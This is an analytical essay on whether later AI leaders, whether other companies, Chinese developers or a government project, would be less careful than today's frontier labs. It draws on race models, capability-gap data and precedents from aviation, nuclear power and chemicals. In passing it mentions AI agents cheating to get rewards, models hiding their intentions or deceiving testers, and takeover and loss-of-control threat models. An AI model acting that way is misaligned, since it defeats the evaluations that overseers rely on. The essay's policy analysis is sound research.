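Whether a pioneer keeps its lead also depends on the kind of product. Pioneers of durable goods, where technology changes quickly, failed in 67% of cases, compared with 28% for goods such as soap and soft drinks. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* similarly finds that pioneers had smaller shares and failed more often in markets with strong vintage effects, where later entrants can build with much better technology than the pioneer had. Pioneers also did worse where buyers cared about quality more than variety. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes how latecomers overtake by innovating, as Gillette did to the razor company Star. In all these respects, AI resembles the markets in which leaders don't last.

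Market share is still a poor measure of technical leadership, which is what the argument is about. A company can keep its customers for years after a rival has built something better, because switching is inconvenient. Technical leads are probably shorter than commercial ones, so the evidence on consumer brands may overstate how long incumbents stay ahead.

### The odds over two, ten and twenty years

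These findings at least put bounds on the chance of turnover. If half of all leaders lose their place every five years, as post-war pioneers did, few will last two decades. The early leaders lasted far longer. Golder and Tellis do not report how long, but thirty years is a reasonable guess for the time it took half of them to lose their lead. The last column gives a judgement of the chance that someone other than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind will have the most capable AI.

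| Years from now | If half fall every 5 years | If half fall every 30 years | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 75% | 21% | 50% |
| 20 | 94% | 37% | 75% |

The two-year figure is near the bottom of its range because three companies would all have to fall behind, and the same three were at or near the front two years ago. But Meta is close, and xAI has shown that a newcomer can get close to the front quickly.

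Looking back ten years gives a different impression. In December 2016, Google and DeepMind were in front, OpenAI was a year old, and Anthropic did not exist. Two of today's three leaders reached the front after that. Twenty years ago, Google existed but none of the three laboratories did.

The judgements for ten and twenty years are above the midpoints of their ranges for another reason. If AI still can't do most human work in 2046, it will probably be because today's methods reached a limit, funding ran out, or governments stopped the work. Any of these would weaken the companies that had invested most in today's methods. The same events would therefore cause both the delay and the leaders' decline, which simple half-lives don't account for.

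Someone who puts more weight on AI speeding up its owner's research could reasonably halve the first two figures. A low figure for twenty years is much harder to defend. Premise 2 is therefore weak on short timelines and fairly strong on long ones, at least if "others" can mean any company. So a delay of two or three years that applied to everyone would put little of the present leaders' caution at risk.

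### Whether competition favours careless winners

Turnover would be harmless if the new leaders were as careful as today's. Some people think they cannot be, because safety takes time and money that a careless rival would spend on getting ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this selection effect.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when µ is small.

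The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, or their "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 is just as happy for a rival to succeed, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

How careful the teams choose to be depends on what they know. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s times the enmity e, which is how much more the team values its own safe success than a rival's. But lower safety also raises the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which adds ε/n to the risk with n teams. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five would each choose 0.2.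 A longer timeline that let more companies reach the front could therefore make all of them less careful, including today's leaders.

If the teams in the model know only their own capabilities, a more capable team chooses to be safer because its advantage leaves room for caution. The most capable team always wins, so the winner is also the most careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a narrow lead is less careful. This is a reason to worry about the tiny gaps between today's leaders, but it doesn't support the idea that competition selects for careless developers. All the teams in the model want the same things and differ only in ability.

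To study careless developers, we have to change the model so that each team's safety level is fixed, at 0.3 for a careful team and 0.1 for a careless one. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The careful team's extra safety puts it 0.2 behind, so it wins only if its capability is more than 0.2 higher than its rival's, which happens 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 2). The careless team wins the other 68%. The winner's expected safety is therefore 0.32 × 0.3 + 0.68 × 0.1 = 0.164, compared with 0.2 if a coin toss decided the winner.

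When capabilities range from 0 to 4 instead, the handicap is the same but small compared with the usual difference in ability. The careless team's share of wins falls to 55%, and the winner's expected safety rises to 0.19. Selection for carelessness nearly vanishes, but it partly returns when there are more careless teams. One careful team facing three careless ones would win 25% of the time if habits made no difference, but it wins 20% of the time with this range and only 10% when capabilities range from 0 to 1.

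Which case the AI industry more closely resembles depends on the precaution. Across the whole field, developers differ by most of a year or more. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. With gaps that large, a few weeks of extra testing rarely decides who leads. Among the front three, though, the gap has ranged from about a week to about four months, so a leader that paused for six months would nearly always lose first place. Ordinary diligence therefore does little harm to a developer's competitive position, but long unilateral delays do a great deal, and they are the kind of caution most important to the later-leader argument.

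The later-leader argument does not need a selection effect. If the lead passed at random to one of the other companies in the Safety Index, the new leader's expected score would be 0.75, the average for those companies, compared with 2.32 for the present three. When leaders are unusual in some respect, their replacements will probably be less so. This is regression to the mean, and it seems to be a better reason to accept premise 3 than the idea that careless companies are more likely to take the lead. But it relies on the index, and several of those companies' scores reflect how little they disclose as much as how careless they are.

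### Whether caution pays

Some safety work improves the product, since customers want agents that don't cheat or delete their files, so safety doesn't always slow a team down as the model assumes. Caution may also help a company attract and keep staff, because some of the best AI researchers worry about catastrophe and prefer an employer who does too. Governments can penalize carelessness by fining a company, shutting it out of a market or holding it liable for accidents.

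In the worked case, if a team recovers half of what it spends on safety as extra capability, the careful team's handicap falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the careless team wins 60% of the time instead of 68%. If a team recovers all of it, the two teams are equally likely to win, and if it recovers more than it spends, the careful team has the advantage.

The current rankings seem to support this view. In November 2026 the top three developers on the Artificial Analysis index were also the top three in the Safety Index, in the same order. If capability and safety were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 84 chance that the three safest of nine companies were also the three most capable. Competition has not so far kept careful companies from leading.

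The match between leading and being cautious does not show that caution put these companies in the lead. They can afford large safety teams because they are rich, and they have more reason to test for dangerous abilities because their models are more likely to have them. Two of them also started early, when the people who wanted to build human-level AI were often the people who feared it. Any of these factors would produce the same ranking even if caution cost a company money every year.

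Individual decisions are more revealing, though the evidence from them is mixed. Google and Anthropic both had chatbots before ChatGPT appeared but held them back. Google lost the lead to OpenAI, and Anthropic missed the chance to launch what became the industry's most famous product. Yet four years later Anthropic ranked first on both the Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis indexes. It evidently survived giving up some months of sales, but it kept training and improving its models in the meantime. No frontier developer has yet tested what would happen if it stopped training for long.

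Customers can reward only the safety work they can see. They notice within weeks when a company makes its agents reliable. If the company spends six months checking whether an unreleased model is hiding its intentions and finds nothing, it is left with an older product and can't prove that the check was worthwhile. Customers even object to some precautions, as when they complained that Anthropic's models refused too many requests. The market will probably keep favouring developers whose products behave well in everyday use, but it has little means of rewarding protection against rare disasters unless insurers, courts or regulators put a price on the risk before a disaster happens.

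## Whether leadership by China or by a government would be less careful

Leadership by China and leadership by a government raise different questions, though people who worry about who will lead AI in ten or twenty years often mention them together. China's best AI developers are mostly companies competing for customers, much like their American rivals. The first government to run its own frontier project might well be the American one.

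### How far behind Chinese developers are

Published estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to most of a year. Stanford University's AI Index put them 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Within a day, it overtook Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to become the first Chinese model to lead a popular leaderboard for front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

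The gap looks larger when measured in time. Epoch AI finds that American companies built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned at the end of November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

A test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, helps explain the disagreement. In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested so far. The model was about two months behind the best American ones on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on a set that CAISI had committed to in advance, which included some private tests.

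| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench, private (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% (estimated) | 71% |

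A small percentage gap can understate the difference between two models when both are close to full marks. On the science questions, DeepSeek's model was only six percentage points behind but made two and a half times as many mistakes. On the harder and less familiar tests, it was more than 30 points behind.

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the science questions, and its estimate of the gap is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months. This is some evidence that CAISI didn't pick unflattering tests, even though it belongs to a government that wants the United States to lead. Timing adds some error to any such estimate. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that companies release models weeks or months apart, so comparing a model with the nearest rival above or below it gives a gap that is too long or too short. He prefers to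 compare trend lines. Seven or eight months is a reasonable overall figure for the gap.

In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models in at least one dangerous skill, hacking. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target program in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

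### What could close the gap

Chinese developers starting eight months behind would have to progress a third faster than American ones to catch up in two years, because they would need to make 32 months' worth of American progress in 24. To catch up over ten years they would need to be only about 7% faster, and over twenty about 3%, so a modest but lasting advantage in talent, electricity or manufacturing could be enough. This is the main reason a Chinese lead is unlikely on short timelines but quite possible on long ones.

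Distillation has helped Chinese developers keep up. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 academic papers, patents, job ads, and company and government documents that describe increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models. Distillation partly makes up for the advanced chips that US export controls keep out of China. But it would work less well if American companies kept their strongest models for internal use, because outsiders could not collect those models' outputs.

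Chips could matter more over a decade or two. Ahmed lists export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry working around its shortage of computing power through changes to hardware, data and open models. Export controls that hold a country back for three years also give it a strong reason to build its own chip supply over fifteen years. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its best means of slowing Chinese developers.

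Forethought's note on timelines argues that if automation comes late, the burst of progress that follows is more likely to depend on how fast a country can produce chips, and less on clever software. China may be better than the United States at expanding industrial production quickly. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that Chinese firms will by then have mastered the hardest steps in making advanced chips.

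### Forethought's probabilities

The note also gives its two authors' estimates of who would come out ahead. A "decisive advantage" here means a lead large enough for one country to impose its will on all the others.

| AI research automated in | First author: China gains a decisive advantage | First author: the US gains one | Second author: some country gains one | Second author: the US wins the race, not China |
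|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| 2035 | 30% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| 2045 | 50% | 35% | 60% | 50% |

The two authors' figures for China are further apart than they look, because they answered different questions. If the country that wins the race is the one that might gain the advantage, the second author's figures imply a chance of about 5%, 15% and 30% that China gains it. Both authors still think a Chinese victory becomes several times more likely between 2027 and 2045. Both call their method rough, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

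These estimates were made to work out how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover, not how likely a takeover is. The first author assumed a 50% chance that a Chinese decisive advantage would leave fewer than 20 people holding extreme power. For an American advantage, he assumed a 22% chance in 2027, falling to 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045 because slower progress would make a coup harder. On those assumptions, the overall chance of extreme concentration of power is about 24% in 2027, nearly four fifths of it from an American advantage, and about 27% in 2045, nearly all of it from a Chinese one.

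Premise 3 is about whether later leaders would be careless about losing control of their AI. A dictatorship could be very bad for its subjects and still control its AI very strictly. So although people can reasonably fear a world run by a handful of officials in Beijing, that is not a reason to think those officials would be careless in this sense.

### What the Chinese state does about the risk

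China had binding national rules for generative AI before the United States or the European Union did. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and content. If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. More recently, the government banned AI partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing group that researches AI safety.

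These rules get the state used to checking models before release, but they give little protection against a takeover. They do not apply to models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, which is how a model that helps to build its own successors would first be used. The rules also require output to respect "core socialist values". The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political aims constrain companies and scientists, and that parts of the official idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who sincerely cares about AI *anquan* can mainly mean political stability.

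China's government has been slower to add binding AI law since 2023. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes officials as much more cautious about regulating than before and reliant on a standards body, TC260, to maintain their influence. TC260 helped issue the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version, released in September 2025, includes loss of human control over AI among its concerns. The framework is not binding, but it may preview technical standards and perhaps future regulations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A later TC260 report on AI agents mostly covered everyday risks such as data leaks, but it also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

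Official statements on extreme risks have become more frequent. In January 2025, one of China's seven most senior officials warned the World Economic Forum about unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The next month, Chinese institutions launched an association they present as their counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In September 2026, the government's AI regulator warned of loss of control and of AI's use in biology, and TC260 issued a third version of the framework, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

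It is unclear how high these worries rank. Around the end of 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control but gave the problem a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). In a conference speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" AI and also warned about how fast the technology was advancing. American leaders often combine enthusiasm and warning in the same way, and neither country's speeches show what officials would do if safety required a damaging delay.

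### What Chinese companies do

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Companies can also volunteer for safety assessments by CAICT, a government research academy that has opened applications for its 2026 round, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in 2025 and published a frontier risk framework with Concordia AI that includes "red lines" no model should cross. But that laboratory does not build China's strongest models. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no such framework when the Safety Index reviewers failed all three on existential safety.

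Tests of the models depend less on disclosure than the index does, and they also show weak protection against misuse. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when told to. Moonshot released the model's weights anyway. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

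Beijing evidently did not consider that an unacceptable risk. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers the same about the open release of two earlier models, DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because Beijing did not intervene. Open release benefits China because developers around the world come to depend on Chinese technology and perhaps think better of the country. China introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end open release.

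Some companies have since become more careful. In September, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. By the end of October, ByteDance had a new safety department and Moonshot had acted to curb Kimi's use in cyberattacks. DeepSeek had also worked on stopping its agents from cheating to get rewards. Concordia AI, which reported all of these steps, has an interest in encouraging Chinese developers, and none of the steps required a company to give up much. But Moonshot acted within about three months of the Anglo-American test, so outside criticism can evidently have some effect.

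### Would a Chinese leader be less careful?

The argument that China would be a less careful leader rests mainly on its companies' practices. China's strongest developers test less, publish less about extreme risks and give away models whose safeguards don't work. News of safety problems might also spread slowly. In early 2003, Chinese officials concealed the spread of the SARS virus for months before the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. An engineer who found signs that a prized national model was deceiving its testers might be unable to warn anyone outside the company, and an official who received the warning might choose not to pass it on.

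One argument that Chinese leadership would not be less careful is that the state has great power over companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology firm, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest offering ever. The regulators acted for financial and political reasons, but it is hard to imagine their American counterparts stopping a national champion so abruptly. The ruling party fears any rival centre of power, so it might take uncontrollable AI seriously if it came to believe the risk was real. Chinese developers may also be less eager to reach the most dangerous stage of AI development. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, thinks they care less than Americans do about AGI or AI that improves itself and more about practical uses (The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*), though DeepSeek's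 founder has said he is aiming for AGI.

Some of today's evidence about Chinese developers also reflects the fact that they are behind. A trailing company can win users by giving its model away, but a leading company that did so would give its rivals its advantage. The leading company's models would also be more dangerous, so the government would have more reason to intervene. But a government that had just overtaken the United States after two decades of trying might be very reluctant to pause.

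If a Chinese company took the lead in the next two or three years, it would probably be less careful than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because its weaker safety practices would have little time to improve. By 2045, the character of the Chinese state would matter more than Moonshot's safeguards in 2026. The thin evidence about 2045 supports only a slight expectation that a leading Chinese developer would be less careful, mostly because of secrecy and the difficulty of reporting bad news in China.

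### A national project

A government could take over existing AI companies, merge them into a single programme, or build its own laboratory. Researchers at Forethought think government control becomes more likely the longer advanced AI takes to arrive. This makes sense, because officials would have more time to notice how much power was at stake.

A government project would probably be more secret. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to a journalist, which is how the public knows that many employees distrust their companies' strongest internal models. In a classified programme, those conversations could be crimes. Only researchers with a security clearance could examine the models, and they could not publish what they found. Officials who wanted advice on alignment would have far fewer people to ask, and might not know who had been left out.

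A government-led project would also be more likely to serve military ends. Soldiers want weapons that obey orders, so a defence ministry has its own reason to solve part of the alignment problem. But it would also want AI that can deceive, break into computers and act without human approval. Developers who fear an AI takeover try to keep models from learning or using these abilities. If an enemy seemed close to having such a system, the ministry would be under great pressure to deploy its own before anyone fully understood it.

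A national project, on the other hand, has no quarterly results or impatient customers, so it could spend a year on safety work that produced nothing to sell. The intelligence services could help it protect its models from foreign spies, which matters because Anthropic has said that a company acting alone may be unable to meet the highest security standard. Unlike a company, a government can also order its domestic rivals to stop.

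The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a rough idea of when merging rivals would improve safety. When no team knows anyone's capability and µ = 1, n teams with enmity e each choose a safety level of 1/(en). Six companies with an enmity of 0.5 would each choose a safety level of 0.33. If two governments with the maximum enmity of 1 absorbed them, the level would rise to 0.5. But if there were only three companies, their safety level would be 0.67, and the same merger would lower it to 0.5. If the model is roughly right, a national project therefore looks better when there are many competing companies than when there are a few moderately friendly ones.

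Military nuclear programmes show that governments can differ greatly in how carefully they handle similar technology. By its own account, the US Navy has run reactors at sea since the 1950s without a reactor accident, while Soviet submarines had several, some of them fatal. Britain showed both care and carelessness at Windscale, where reactors made plutonium for its bomb. Engineers under pressure to increase production reduced the fuel's safety margins, and in 1957 one of the reactors caught fire. Filters in its chimney prevented a much larger release of radiation. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them as a late addition, though colleagues mocked them as a folly. After the fire, the prime minister withheld the full inquiry report from the public.

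### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

No government has run a frontier AI project, but a dispute in 2026 showed how the US government treats a developer's restrictions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

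In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. This chronology comes from a later court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

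The department had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found ample support for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. That ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

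On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The outcome is not final, but the government has mostly won for now.

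The department had a serious argument that a military cannot easily depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of a conflict, and that in a democracy elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide what weapons the country uses. But it could have acted on these concerns by buying from someone else. Instead, it used powers meant for suppliers that endanger national security to punish a company for insisting on two limits. Other developers will have noticed that insisting on limits can lead to this.

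This is only indirect evidence about catastrophe, because the dispute was over what people may do with a model that works as intended, not over whether anyone can control it. A department that rejects limits on surveillance might still refuse to deploy an AI that ignores orders. The administration was also willing to slow AI companies down. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June it was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about safety and national security, even as a new Chinese model seemed to be closing the gap. Together, the two episodes suggest that the government is cautious about who else gets powerful AI but impatient with limits on its own use. A national project with the same attitude might be good at keeping its models away from criminals and spies, but less good at listening to an engineer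 who wanted to stop.

A government can also make the leading company less careful without taking it over, by punishing it for refusing and buying from a more willing rival. All of this happened while today's leaders were still ahead, so AI arriving early would not have prevented it.

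## Whether safety culture could improve with time

Governments can push a leading company towards carelessness, but they can also hold every company to a minimum standard, whoever leads. Safety methods and training could also improve in the years before advanced AI arrives. A leader in 2045 might then be careless by the standards of its day and still run less risk than any developer does now. Premise 5 of the later-leader argument is that such improvement would be too small to offset the loss of today's leaders.

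### What the optimists expect

Optimists expect several changes to reinforce one another. Companies would learn from accidents which precautions they lack, and laws would oblige even reluctant companies to adopt them. Precautions would also become less burdensome. The filters that Anthropic had developed by early 2025 to stop its models from helping people make weapons added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. A redesign a year later cut this to about 1%, an increase that even a company that cares little about catastrophe might accept after refusing the larger one.

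More people are also learning to do safety work. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, a rise of about 40% a year. If the field grew at a third of that rate, it would have about 7,000 people by 2040. A company that took the lead then could hire hundreds of experienced safety engineers, but it might still ignore their advice.

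Slow improvement could be enough. In the invented example used earlier, cutting every developer's risk by a third over fifteen years cancelled the effect of an even chance of a careless leader. That requires risk to fall by only 2.7% a year. A law that affected only careless developers would also help. If it lowered their risk from 20% to 14%, the expected risk would fall from 15% to 12%.

Some industries have improved much faster than 2.7% a year. The optimists' case depends on whether AI is enough like them.

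### How flying became safer

Airline passenger deaths worldwide fell from one per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, which describes research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. That is a decline of about 7% a year. At that rate, the 15% risk in the invented example would fall to about 5% in fifteen years.

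Barnett suggests that the causes include technology such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of two American agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates crashes independently of the airlines and the FAA, and publishes its findings. It cannot punish anyone, which makes people more willing to talk to it. The FAA can fine airlines and ground their planes.

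The industry also learned to collect warnings from flights that landed safely. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood the instructions for their approach. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's. Within two years, the government set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to their regulator.

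Pan Am, Eastern and TWA, three of the major American carriers of the 1960s, had all disappeared by the end of 2001, yet flying kept getting safer. In aviation, at least, the general improvement outweighed any harm from turnover. But the improvement was uneven. Passengers in the countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. China belongs to the safest group, so a one-party state can evidently run a good safety system if it chooses to.

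### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nobody died, but the accident frightened the public and cost billions of dollars. By December, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members' plants. Operators had reason to care about one another's standards, because a meltdown at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

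The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, teams of about 20 people, many on loan from other plants, inspected each site every two years. INPO graded the sites from 1 (best) to 5, and once a year its president read the grades aloud privately to the operators' 26 chief executives. Anyone whose site got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 led to a shutdown. Sites with good grades paid less for insurance, and an operator that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

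INPO had the backing of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which it told about serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep at work. In 1988, after the plant had shut down, INPO helped get the company's leaders fired.

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) tracked unplanned shutdowns at 47 reactors that were already running before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Most such shutdowns begin with an emergency stop, which strains the equipment and can lead to something worse. Compared with 1976–79, the risk of an unplanned shutdown was 20% lower in 1980–85 and almost 50% lower in 1986–91, so most of the gain came more than six years after the accident. The gain was concentrated in the plants with the worst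 records, and most of the others showed no significant change. This matters for the later-leader argument because if the worst operators improve, it is less important who leads.

The industry paid for this improvement, increasing its training staff eightfold between 1979 and 1989 and its full-scale control-room simulators from 12 to 71 by 1988. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that events with serious safety implications fell from almost 2.5 per reactor in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. The NRC was partly evaluating its own work, and none of these figures can separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC, which stationed at least two inspectors at every site. Safety was also profitable. Reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal (2010).

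Even under this system, a hole the size of a football went unnoticed in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio until workers found it in March 2002. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a group critical of the NRC, cites the regulator's own estimate that no American reactor had come closer to a meltdown since Three Mile Island.

### A promise without penalties

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member of the main trade association had to adopt. But members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, with no outside check required, and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

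In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members started out dirtier than average and improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but they still found no sign that joining had helped.

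That second test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for the possibility that companies joined because they had trouble cutting pollution. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they also found no benefit on average, and in some versions of the analysis, air pollution from members' plants worsened by 7–9% relative to comparable plants. Both studies measured routine pollution, so Responsible Care might have done better at preventing accidents like Bhopal.

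King and Lenox suggest that a voluntary code can hide the worst companies that sign it, because all the signatories look alike from outside. The industry later added outside checks and a system for disciplining members. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that King's more recent research suggests these changes helped, though he was also describing the influence of his own work.

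### How Boeing's record decayed

Boeing spent decades earning a reputation for careful engineering. Then two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals.

Boeing had developed the MAX in a hurry to compete with a more efficient Airbus, and the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Many former engineers trace the decline to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which, they say, managers cared more about costs and the share price. That account is hard to test, but Boeing's safety problems continued after the crashes. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts.

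Boeing became less careful while it was still at the top of its industry, under pressure from a close rival, which is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone relying on today's AI leaders. However, airline passengers were safer in 2018–22, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, than in the decade before. The wider system limited the damage from Boeing's decline, as investigators worked out what had gone wrong and regulators around the world grounded the plane.

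### Which of the conditions AI meets

Safety improved most where accidents were visible and left people alive to study them, where independent investigators examined them, and where poor safety had consequences for those responsible.

| Case | Visible, survivable accidents | Independent checks | Penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deaths per boarding fell by 97% in about 50 years |
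| US nuclear operators after 1979 | Yes | Yes, by the NRC and other operators | Yes | Risk of unplanned shutdowns halved in about ten years |
| Responsible Care in its first decade | Yes | No | Almost none | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| Boeing before the MAX crashes | Few | Weakened, as Boeing staff certified much of the plane | Seldom used | Standards decayed |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Yes, though companies may notice late | Few | New and mostly untested | Mixed |

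The contrast between INPO and Responsible Care suggests that these conditions are necessary, though a handful of well-known cases cannot prove it. Each program was an industry's attempt to save its shared reputation after a notorious accident. King and Lenox point out that there were fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, that regulation spared the operators much of the usual competition, and that the NRC could step in if they cheated. AI has few frontier developers, which should help, but they compete fiercely. The leading labs founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share research and good practice, which makes it more like early Responsible Care than like INPO. If the labs tried to punish one another, they might break antitrust law.

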